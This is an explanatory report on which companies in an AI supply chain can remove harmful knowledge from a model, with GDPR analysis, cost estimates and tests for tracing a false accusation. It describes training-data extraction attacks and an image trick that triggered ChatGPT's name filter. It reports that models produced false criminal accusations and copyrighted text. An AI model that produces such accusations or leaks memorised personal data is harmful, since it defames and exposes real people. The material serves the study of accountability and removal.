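# Who must remove harmful knowledge from an AI model when different companies develop, host and deploy it

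## The parties, the places knowledge is stored and the kinds of removal

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and store what the model has learned. Most of that knowledge is harmless, but some models can recite a novel that is still in copyright, repeat private details about a living person or give useful advice on building a weapon, and some image models can make illegal pictures. In this report, *harmful knowledge* means anything a model can produce that someone has a legal right or a safety reason to have removed.

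Different companies often train, store, run and sell the same model. This complicates removal because the company that receives a complaint may have no access to the weights.

### The parties and how they combine

The *developer* trains the original, or base, model. A *repository host*, such as Hugging Face, stores model files for others to download. An *inference host* runs a trained model on its own machines (this is called inference) and sends back the outputs. A *fine-tuner* trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The result is a *derived model*, a term that also covers merged, compressed and otherwise altered versions. An *application builder* puts a model into a product that people use.

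Researchers divide the AI supply chain in several ways. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of one organisation that trains a language model and a healthcare app maker that fine-tunes it, and argues that this split makes it less clear who is responsible for a fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) names a developer, a deployer and a user, and points out that nobody controls the whole chain. These three parties are too few for questions of removal, because hosts have the model's files and the division doesn't treat them as a separate party.

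One company can hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Hugging Face stores files and also passes users' requests to companies that run the models. Its *Inference Providers documentation* lists 18 such services, including one of its own. By default, each request goes to the fastest one available, so a user may reach different inference hosts on different days without noticing.

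In the simplest arrangement, one company develops, hosts and deploys the model, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. A developer can also sell access to a closed model through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send requests to the developer's machines. The application builder sends text and gets text back, but never holds the weights.

Cloud companies also resell closed models, under varying arrangements. AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS also says that a customer who fine-tunes a model on that service gets a private copy, which adds another set of weights that the developer cannot reach. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it sells on its cloud, as InfoQ (2026) reported, but Anthropic runs its Claude models there, even when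 they are on Microsoft's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. A customer who buys both through Microsoft's catalogue therefore has to deal with two operators.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, divide the roles among the most parties. The Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between two universities and the national supercomputing centre, trains an open-weight model called Apertus, and Hugging Face stores it. Hugging Face (2025) explained that a nonprofit project, Public AI, runs the model on computer clusters that national and industry partners donate. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the chatbot, built on Apertus, that the project offers the public. After version 1.5 came out in July 2026, a third party posted *Apertus 1.5 8B — Text-Only Conversion*, a repackaged text-only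 copy, in a separate repository. At least three parties besides the developer then had a working copy of some version.

### How a model comes to hold knowledge

Training software feeds the model passages from a very large collection of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and style across the whole network. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single item from a model's weights the way one can delete a row from a database.

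Models retain some passages of their training text more or less word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so a model that gives each correct token a 90% chance gets the whole run right about once in 200 tries. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least one in a thousand.

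By that measure most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. It had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and it produced a near-perfect copy of the latter when given only the opening words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports recovering nearly the full text of two in-copyright books from a closed commercial model, though most of the experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less.

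A model can store only a limited amount in this way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could do better than chance only on strings it had stored. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. They had at most 1.5 billion weights, but if the figure holds at larger sizes, a model with 70 billion weights can store about 250 billion bits, or 32 gigabytes. The 70-billion-weight version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to its model card, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*. Morris and colleagues put that amount of text at around 7 terabytes. The model's capacity would be about half a percent of that, so most of the training text could leave only general traces.

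So a document's presence in the training data does not prove that the model holds its content. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) add in *Models in the dark* that a model can also output claims that no training document contained, because it inferred them or made them up (an error known as hallucination). Anyone who wants to know what a model holds therefore has to test the model itself.

### The other places knowledge can sit

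The knowledge in an answer may also come from somewhere other than the base model's weights. The developer or its suppliers usually keep the training data after training, and the data can be used to train the next model.

A fine-tuner may put new knowledge in an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights used with a model whose own weights stay frozen. In LoRA, a widely used type, each adapted weight matrix *W* acts as *W* + (*a*/*r*)*BA*, where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices, *r* is the width they share and *a* is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of width 16 adds only 131,072.

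Such a file can still hold a good deal of information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that LoRA adapters on a small test model stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets planted in the training examples, and 60% of the information in eight-digit secrets. People publish adapters as separate files, and may have trained them on clinical notes or customer conversations. An adapter can carry harmful knowledge that the base model never had, and someone can delete the adapter without changing the base model.

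A *retrieval store* is a collection of documents that an application searches, adding what it finds to the model's input. Live web search does the same with the open internet. A chatbot can therefore repeat an accusation from an old newspaper article even if its weights contain nothing about the person. Text in the input can also undo the effect of removing knowledge from the weights. Bogen and colleagues warn that knowledge removed from a model can return through the prompt, after which the model behaves as if it had never lost it.

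### Who asks for what to be removed

For *personal data*, meaning information about an identifiable person, the removal request normally comes from that person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask for their data to be erased in certain cases and corrected if wrong. For a *protected work*, such as a novel or a photograph, the request comes from the rights holder, such as an author or publisher. For the *ability to make illegal images*, especially sexual images of children, the request comes from victims and the authorities. For *knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks*, usually nobody has a personal legal claim to removal. A safety tester or the developer's own staff may ask for it, but they have to rely on persuasion, company policy or whatever duties public law imposes.

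These kinds of knowledge also differ in how much there is to delete. A novel is a definite text that a developer can search for in a dataset. Bogen and colleagues contrast such discrete items with what they call latent information, patterns that a model picks up across many documents. One of their examples is how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model might piece together from ordinary chemistry that no one would think of deleting. Illegal images fall in between. Bogen and colleagues note that developers may have to delete these images from the training data, but that this may not stop a model from producing new ones.

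### The kinds of removal

People use the word "removal" for at least five measures, and most of them leave the knowledge in some set of weights.

| Measure | What it changes | What happens to knowledge in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting training data | The dataset | It stays in every model that has already learned it |
| Retraining from scratch | A new model replaces the old one | The new weights carry no trace of the deleted items, though the model may still produce similar content |
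| Unlearning | The existing weights | It may disappear, weaken or merely become harder to bring out |
| Filtering outputs | Software around the model | It stays |
| Withdrawing the model | Who can obtain or use it | It stays in every surviving copy |

Deleting an item from the dataset affects only models trained afterwards, so a developer who wants the full effect has to retrain. Researchers judge other removal methods against *retraining*, but it is often too expensive for today's large models. It can also leave the knowledge in place if related material stays in the dataset. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image model whose makers left in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse out of the training data. Personal photographs that included the character remained, and the model could still draw him.

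*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned something, without full retraining. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods for language models, separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended to suppress it, and concludes that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Some suppression methods also alter the weights, so a developer cannot prove that the knowledge is gone just by showing that the weights have changed. Graßhoff and colleagues add that performance can fall sharply as the amount of unlearned data grows, and that an attacker who can query the model before and after the change can sometimes reconstruct the data the developer meant to protect.

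An *output filter* is software that blocks or alters certain answers without changing the model's weights. It costs much less than retraining, but it works only where someone has installed it, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. The filter also has to detect what it blocks, so the system must keep some information about the unwanted material.

*Withdrawal* works well for a closed model that one company runs and poorly for an open-weight one. In 2025 Google's open-weight model Gemma invented criminal allegations against a US senator, Marsha Blackburn. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, one of its own services, but left it available to developers (Android Authority, *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025). Blackburn objected that people had downloaded the model more than 200 million times and that hundreds of applications already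 ran on its weights (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). These figures come from the complainant, but withdrawing the model would be just as difficult with a tenth of the downloads.

The Swiss AI Initiative has tried to plan for removal requests in advance. In the card for its 2025 model, it told users to check back for an output filter that would reflect the deletion requests it had received, though none was available yet. The initiative's later card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, still offers no filter. Instead, the initiative promises to update the filters on the training data and to release new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to replace their copy every six months, but nothing in the plan makes them do so. Even the new version may retain deleted items, because version 1.5 was trained starting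 from version 1.0's weights. A cleaner dataset keeps the model from learning a deleted item again, but does not by itself remove what version 1.0 had already learned.

### A fictional chain: companies A to E

Suppose developer A trains a language model with 70 billion weights and releases them for anyone to download. Repository host B stores the files. Fine-tuner C downloads the weights, trains the model further on its own data and publishes the derived model. Inference host D runs C's version on its machines. Application builder E pays D for access and sells a chatbot built on the model, with a retrieval store and live web search attached. E has never held the weights, and A does not know E exists.

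E receives two complaints, because its name is on the product. One is from a woman with no criminal record who found that the chatbot calls her a criminal. The other is from a safety tester who found that it gives dangerous help with a weapon.

The accusation may come from A's training data, C's training data, a document in E's store or a web page, or the model may have invented it, as Gemma did. E can filter answers about the woman that same day, but if the fault lies in the weights, every other product built on C's model, and perhaps on A's, can keep repeating the accusation. The woman has legal rights against whichever company owes her a response. The tester usually has no such rights and probably cannot point to one document as the source. A filter at E would not resolve the tester's complaint either, because anyone who wants the weapons help can download the model from B and run it without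 E.

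## Finding which component holds the knowledge and who can change it

An application may add documents, hidden instructions and filters to a model, and the model may be a base model that someone else has fine-tuned. A tester can find out which of these supplied a harmful answer by removing them one at a time and asking the same question again. This works for a false accusation, a passage from a novel or advice on a weapon, but not for illegal images, because reproducing them may be a crime.

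### Testing one component at a time

The tester first has to reproduce the answer. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce an accusation one time and a harmless reply the next. If 5% of answers contain the accusation, a tester who asks 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95^20). After 60 tries the chance is still about 5%. Each try needs a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, since earlier messages could otherwise supply the accusation. The tester should also record the exact wording, the time, the model version and any documents that the application fetched.

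The person who complains often has the best starting point. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority, a developer may ask people for the prompts they think reveal their data. CNIL also recommends that developers have their own procedure for questioning the model with carefully chosen prompts.

Next, the tester switches off web search and the retrieval store. If the accusation stops, the fetched documents probably played a part, and the tester should read them. One of them may make the accusation, or they may be accurate and the model may have misread them. In 2024 a German court reporter, Martin Bernklau, looked himself up in Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which described him as a child abuser and a conman. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) explained that he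 had covered the trials of people who committed such crimes. A model can make this mistake in training or when it reads search results. In either case the articles are accurate, so there is nothing in them to correct.

Search can also hide a fault in the weights. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. ChatGPT stopped making the accusation once it began to search the web for people's names, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, the privacy organisation that took up his case. The false information may still be in the model, so a tester has to compare answers with search on and off even when the application seems to have stopped repeating the claim.

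If the accusation still appears without search or stored documents, the tester queries the derived model without the application, either through the inference host's API or by running downloaded weights. The version and settings should match the application's. If the accusation disappears, the likely cause is either the application's hidden instructions or that the application uses a different model from the one the tester expected. If the accusation appears only in this test, a filter in the application was probably hiding it. Inference hosts can add filters too, so downloaded weights give a cleaner test.

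The last step is to ask the base model the question. Many base models have only learned to continue text and may not answer questions, so the tester should also give the model the start of a sentence to complete. The wording must be neutral, such as a name followed by "is", because a name followed by "was convicted of" may lead the model to invent a crime for anybody.

If the base model produces the same accusation, the derived model probably inherited it. If only the derived model produces it, the most likely sources are the fine-tuner's data and any adapter. The tester can check the adapter by running the model with and without it. Even then, the accusation may have come from the base model, because fine-tuning can bring out something that the base model contained but rarely produced.

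An outsider can do all this only if the weights are open or the companies involved give access. Even then, finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that people who test a model from outside may wrongly conclude that it does not hold their data. Developers can also plant random pieces of information ("canaries") in the training data and later check whether the model leaks them. But they have to plant the canaries before training, and the check measures how much a model leaks in general, which may not settle one person's complaint.

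### Answers that no training text contained

Once tests show that the accusation comes from the weights, the developer or fine-tuner still has to find out whether the model learned it from the training data or made it up. If the company still has that data, CNIL suggests searching it for the person and then testing whether the model memorised the passages found. If no training document contains the accusation, the model inferred or invented it.

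Someone without the training data can get some evidence of whether the model memorised a claim or invented it by asking the same question several times. A memorised claim tends to keep the same details, while an invented one often changes between answers. The tester can also swap in made-up names. If the model makes accusations about many of those names too, it tends to invent crimes in general and probably holds no specific information about the person who complained.

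An answer that contains true details may still be invented. According to noyb's complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority, ChatGPT's answer about Holmen correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap it gave between two sons was about right. The model may have learned some of these facts in training and got others right by chance.

Whether a model learned an accusation or invented it affects the choice of remedy. If the model learned it from a document, the developer can delete the document and retrain. If the model invented it, there is no document to delete, and a model retrained on the corrected dataset may well invent it again. noyb instead asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it stopped producing false results about Holmen.

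### Complaints that reach the wrong party

Most people who complain will not have run any of these tests. CNIL warns that a person may wrongly believe a model contains their data when the answer came from a web search or a knowledge base attached to it. They may then write to the developer, which can search its training data, test its weights thoroughly and truthfully reply that it found nothing to remove, while the document stays in the application's knowledge base.

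According to CNIL, the company that supplies the system has to deal with requests about the knowledge base if it built that knowledge base in, but if a third party added it, people have to send their requests to that third party.

That is sensible, but it assumes the person can tell who added what, and a chatbot's users rarely can. People can also make the opposite mistake and complain to the application builder about a fault in the base model. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that companies in these chains typically know only their immediate neighbours. A builder that receives a complaint may therefore have to ask its inference host whose model it is using.

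The application builder is usually best placed to run the first two tests, because it can switch off its own search and retrieval and may have logs of what the system fetched. If the builder replies only that it did not train the model, it skips the part of the investigation that only it can do.

### What each party can change

The table shows what each party can technically do in a chain built on an open-weight model. A licence, a contract or the law may require a party to use one of these abilities or forbid it from doing so.

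| Party | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain or unlearn the base model; filter its own service; withdraw its own downloads; notify recipients it knows of | Control over downloaded copies; the application's logs and retrieval store |
| Repository host | Withdraw the files; put a warning on the download page; notify users whose downloads it recorded | Training data; logs of what the model outputs elsewhere; control over downloaded copies |
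| Fine-tuner | Redo its own fine-tuning; unlearn or withdraw the derived model; delete an adapter; notify the developer and its own users | The developer's training data; money for full retraining |
| Inference host | Filter answers for all its customers; unlearn its own copy; replace or stop running the model; notify customers | Training data; the application's retrieval store; money for full retraining |
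| Application builder | Edit the retrieval store; switch off search; filter answers; change models; notify its supplier | Weights; training data; money for full retraining |

The developer of a closed model often runs the inference as well. When it does, it can change the weights in one place and affect every application that uses its API, which makes the first row much stronger.

A repository host has the weights, so in principle it could run an unlearning method on them. But it would then be publishing an altered model under someone else's name, without the training data or expertise to check the result. Taking the files down fits its role better.

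Developers of open-weight models often leave filtering to the companies that build on them. In its model card for Llama 3.1, Meta (2024) says the models are not designed to be deployed on their own and expects builders to add safeguards. Meta supplies some tools for this, but builders can leave them out, and a safeguard made for general dangers will not detect that a claim about one particular woman's criminal record is false.

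### What retraining, unlearning and filtering cost

Retraining is the most thorough of these remedies, and its price explains why companies resist it. *ÜberWeb*, a study of training data, uses the standard approximation for the computing work that training takes, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) sets out:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 arises because, for each token, the software does about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

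6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, when training its largest Llama 3 model. At that speed, the job takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours. A company with 1,000 chips would need six months, and one with 16,000 would need eleven days. At $2 per chip-hour, the job would cost about $8.8 million.

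Real training runs of this size have taken longer. Meta reports using 6.4 million H100 hours to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on just over 15 trillion tokens, and 7 million for the same size of Llama 3.1. At $2 an hour, these runs would cost $12.8 million and $14 million.

The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Renting without a long contract can cost much more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour. A fair estimate for one retraining run is therefore about $8 million to $16 million, not counting staff, data preparation and the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

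Smaller models are far cheaper to retrain. A full training run in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that built research models from scratch, took about 15,600 H100 hours, which would cost some $31,000 at $2 an hour. So a developer of small models cannot just cite the cost of retraining a large one. Whether the cost of retraining a small model excuses a refusal is a legal question of proportionality.

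The same formula gives a rough price for unlearning. Suppose a developer runs an unlearning method over 100 million tokens, which include the material to remove and ordinary text that helps the model keep its other abilities. For a model with 70 billion weights, this takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 29 chip-hours, and costs $58. Some methods also run a second copy of the model for comparison, and a developer would probably need many attempts. A hundred attempts would cost less than $6,000 at this rate. Most of the expense would be staff to choose the material and check the result, which may not last.

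A filter that looks for a name costs almost nothing to run. A more careful one might use a second model to read each answer. Reading takes about two operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 8 × 10¹² operations to check a 500-token answer. Checking a million answers would take about 5.6 chip-hours, or $11. Chips often work less efficiently when they serve users than when they train, but even ten times the cost would be only $110. Unlike an unlearning run, a filter has to keep running in every application that needs it for as long as the model is in use.

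Counting only computing costs, retraining is about 150,000 times as expensive as a single unlearning run of this size, so every party has a strong reason to try the cheaper measures first. That is also the right order for an urgent complaint, as long as everyone understands that the filter does not correct the model itself.

### The names that ChatGPT would not write

A filter may cover only some of the ways people use a model. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it reached the name "David Mayer". It also stopped at several other names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, both of whom ChatGPT had earlier falsely accused. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the behaviour to a fixed filter on the output. The names did not cause the problem in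 OpenAI's API or in its testing site for software developers. In *3rd December 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison also noted that the problem affected only the consumer apps.

The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reported that OpenAI first said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the glitch. These statements did not explain the other names. Ars Technica inferred that the filter began with Hood, who had threatened to sue in 2023 and settled after OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements about him.

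ChatGPT's behavior is consistent with a filter outside the model. According to The Wall Street Journal, ChatGPT began to answer the question about Mayer, then deleted the text and displayed an error message. The model had evidently produced an answer that another component removed. The filter did not apply to developers who used OpenAI's models through the API, although OpenAI ran both services. Ars Technica tested whether the API would handle the names, but not whether it still repeated the old accusations, so the false claims may have survived.

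The filter was also crude. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer, hid the name in faint letters in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Blocking a whole name removes true statements along with false ones. According to noyb, OpenAI argued in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

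Companies still make fixes that cover only one product. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make undressed images of women and children, the company limited Grok's image generation on the social network X to paying users. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people make images without a subscription.

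A repair can also fail in the product where a company made it. After a data protection office contacted Microsoft about Bernklau, Copilot's accusations against him stopped but returned a few days later, according to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. A tester should therefore repeat the original questions after a few days and again whenever the model or its search system changes.

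### Tracing the accusation in the fictional chain

The woman who complained to application builder E has sent it the question she asked the chatbot, which gives her full name and home town and asks who she is. E asks the same question in 60 new conversations with web search and the retrieval store switched on, and the chatbot calls her a criminal in 3 of them. With both switched off, it does so in 21. The documents in the store are therefore not the source. Web search has been hiding the problem by giving the model true information about her.

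E then sends the question straight to inference host D, without the chatbot's instructions or filters. The accusation appears in 23 of 60 answers from fine-tuner C's model, about as often as before, so E's instructions are not the cause either. C's model page lists developer A's model as the base. E rents access to that base model for an hour and gets the accusation in 17 of 60 answers. The difference between 17 and 23 could be chance. If the base model had produced no accusations, C's training data would have been the likely source, and C could have redone its fine-tuning at a small fraction of the cost of retraining A's model.

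The answers accuse her of fraud in one try and of assault in another. E replaces her name with those of ten invented people from the same town, and the model calls four of them criminals too. This suggests the base model is inventing crimes. A can confirm this by searching its training data, where her name appears once, on a sports club's page that lists her as treasurer.

Retraining without that page would cost A perhaps $9 million and might change nothing, since the page is harmless and the model also accuses people who do not exist. A is more likely to fix the problem by training the model further to answer "I don't know" when it has no information about a private person. That would help everyone the model might accuse, but only in copies that receive the new weights. C would have to rebuild its derived model on those weights.

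In the meantime, D can filter answers about the woman for all its customers, including E. But A will not learn of the fault unless somebody reports it. If the woman agrees, E should send A, C and D the prompts, the model versions and the counts from each test.

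## Deciding who is the data controller

Developer A can repair the model that generates the accusation against the woman, but the law might not require A to do it. Data protection law places most duties, including the duty to answer people who want their data erased or corrected, on the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to collect, store, publish or otherwise process personal data. *Joint controllers* make these decisions together. A *processor* handles the data for a controller and only on the controller's instructions.

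In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained how it would apply this test to generative AI. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the three roles are the same there. According to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a controller makes the overarching decisions, such as what types of data to use, where to get them and what to use them for. A processor can make day-to-day choices, such as which hardware to use.

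The ICO looks at who has real influence, so a company is not a processor just because a contract calls it one. In one of the ICO's examples, a consultancy analyses the queries people type into another company's application. The consultancy is a processor if it follows the company's instructions, but it may be a joint controller if the instructions are vague and it relies heavily on its own judgement. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) makes a similar distinction for suppliers that develop AI systems to order. The supplier is a processor if the customer chooses both the purpose and the techniques, but a controller if the customer only names a goal and leaves the design to the supplier.

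The test applies to each activity separately, so one company can hold several roles. A developer that trains a model on data it has chosen is the controller for that work. If it then fine-tunes a private copy on a hospital's records, following the hospital's instructions, it is probably the hospital's processor. If it also uses those records to improve its own models, it is a controller for that use.

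### Whether the weights contain personal data

Nobody can be the controller of model weights that contain no personal data. A company could store, copy and publish those weights freely, and data protection law would cover only the training data, the prompts and the outputs.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took up this question in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) first deals with models that developers design to provide information about people in the training data, such as a model that imitates one person's voice. These can never be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

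- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used, so a model that reliably outputs one person's address does not meet them, even if it protects everyone else's data.

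Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They must also allow for people who get hold of the model without permission. The same model may pass if only a company's employees can query it, but might fail if anyone can download it and attack it by any method.

The developer must demonstrate compliance, and if its documents do not convince an authority, the authority can find that the developer has breached this duty. Passing a test is limited evidence, because it shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried.

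CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the EDPB's conditions into a procedure in which developers try easy attacks first and then harder ones. In one example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then on medical records with the names removed. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text, so the model is not anonymous. The hospital can stop testing and assume that the medical records are just as easy to extract, or keep testing to find out, since the answer affects which safeguards it needs.

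A model can also stop being anonymous when extraction methods improve. CNIL says that a developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours if its supposedly anonymous model leaks personal data, but that the developer may not be at fault if its analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the new attack.

These conditions are hard for a large public model to meet. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of a novel, and a developer that trains on trillions of tokens of web text would have to show that its model does not reproduce anyone's personal details in the same way. A small model trained on carefully filtered data is more likely to meet the conditions.

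### The Hamburg argument and the replies to it

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached the opposite conclusion five months before the EDPB's opinion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. The name "Mia Müller", for example, enters a model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also appear in many other words. In training, the model may learn that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, the German word for "effort"). HmbBfDI sees this as a language pattern that contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

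It contrasts tokens with identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token on its own, those identifiers point to a particular device or car and, through it, to a person.

HmbBfDI also doubts that extraction attacks prove anything about what a model stores. A model may produce a true statement by coincidence, and an attacker needs the original training data to check whether it did. HmbBfDI argues that such attacks may take disproportionate effort and may even be illegal in Germany, so they might not count as means that someone is reasonably likely to use. One research team had reported spending only $200 on an attack. HmbBfDI replied that this covered 25 million queries but not the expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

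A text file that spells out someone's medical history is plainly personal data, even though no single letter in it points to anyone. The argument about tokens fails for the same reason. The test is whether someone can get the information back out. The EDPB takes this approach, reasoning that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models store facts, including facts about people, and that this is partly why they are useful.

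The argument about effort has also weakened over time. Pesch (2025), a German law professor, points out in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that chatbot users can extract training data with a question as simple as "Who is …?", and concludes that someone can almost certainly identify at least some people from any publicly available general-purpose model. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), likewise accepts that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

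HmbBfDI may no longer hold its original view. Pesch reports, citing two unnamed sources, that HmbBfDI expressly gave it up at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. This account is second-hand, and a company would be unwise to rely on either the original view or its withdrawal.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether an application involves personal data from the model's training depends on whether people are reasonably likely to use a prompt that identifies someone. An internal tool that only sorts invoices might then involve no such data, while a public chatbot built on the same weights would.

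This fits recent case law better than the Hamburg thesis does. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the Court of Justice endorsed a "relative" approach in *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it.

### What follows for hosts and downloaders

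The dispute matters most to companies that hold a model but did not train it.

| Question | If the weights contain no personal data | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| Is storing the weights processing? | No | Yes, even if nobody runs the model |
| Does publishing them disclose personal data? | No | Yes, so the publisher needs a legal basis |
| What does the law cover when someone runs the model? | Prompts and outputs | Prompts, outputs and weights |
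| What can a request for erasure concern? | Inputs and outputs | Weights as well |

According to Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), repository host B could store A's model, and a company could keep a downloaded copy, without any duty under data protection law. Duties would begin only when somebody ran the model. The authority still expects a company that runs a model to add filters against extraction and to answer requests about what its system outputs.

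In the EDPB's view, everyone who handles a non-anonymous model needs a role, and controllers also need a legal basis (one of the six grounds on which the GDPR permits processing). CNIL says this applies to distributors and deployers too, though it acknowledges that compliance depends heavily on the developer.

The ICO asked repository hosts how they identify their role, but its response to the consultation left the question unsettled. Under the general test, a host that only stores files for the uploader looks like a processor, while one that promotes models or runs them for its own purposes looks more like a controller because it makes its own decisions. In *Russmedia*, the Court of Justice treated an online marketplace as a controller of personal data in its users' adverts, which makes it harder for hosts to claim that they only store files.

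The relative approach probably does little to help companies that download a general-purpose chatbot model. Anyone who can run the model can type in a name, so they have the means to extract whatever it holds about that person. A data centre that stores encrypted copies without the key has a much better argument for relying on this approach.

According to CNIL, use of a system may also fall outside the GDPR, even though its model contains personal data, if the company provides access without handing over the weights. The system's filters must be strong enough, and nobody must be able to reach the model behind them. The supplier must attack its own system and document the results. A crude block on one name, like the one in ChatGPT, would not be enough, and no filter can take a downloadable model outside the GDPR in this way.

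### When the developer trained the model unlawfully

A developer may have trained its model without a valid legal basis. Developers usually rely on *legitimate interest*, which requires them to show that they need the data for a lawful purpose and that people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. The EDPB considers three situations in which a developer has trained a model unlawfully.

**The same company keeps using the model.** If an authority orders the developer to delete data, the developer cannot keep processing them in its chatbot. Without such an order, the authority must decide case by case whether the breach in training also makes the later use unlawful. If the developer also relies on legitimate interest for the chatbot, the earlier breach weakens its case.

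When another company deploys the model, the authority examines the developer and the deployer separately, because each controller has to ensure that its own processing is lawful. The deployer should have checked where the training data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court had found that the developer broke the law. These checks should be more thorough where the deployment poses greater risks to the people in the training data.

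A deployer can't rely solely on the developer's documents. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB says that an authority may consider this declaration without treating it as conclusive. Filters that the deployer cannot remove may also help the deployer's case.

HmbBfDI would not require such checks, because in its view only the developer is responsible for unlawful training. The law firm Simmons & Simmons warns in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that examining how someone else trained a model takes considerable effort. The objection is fair, especially since many developers publish little about their training data.

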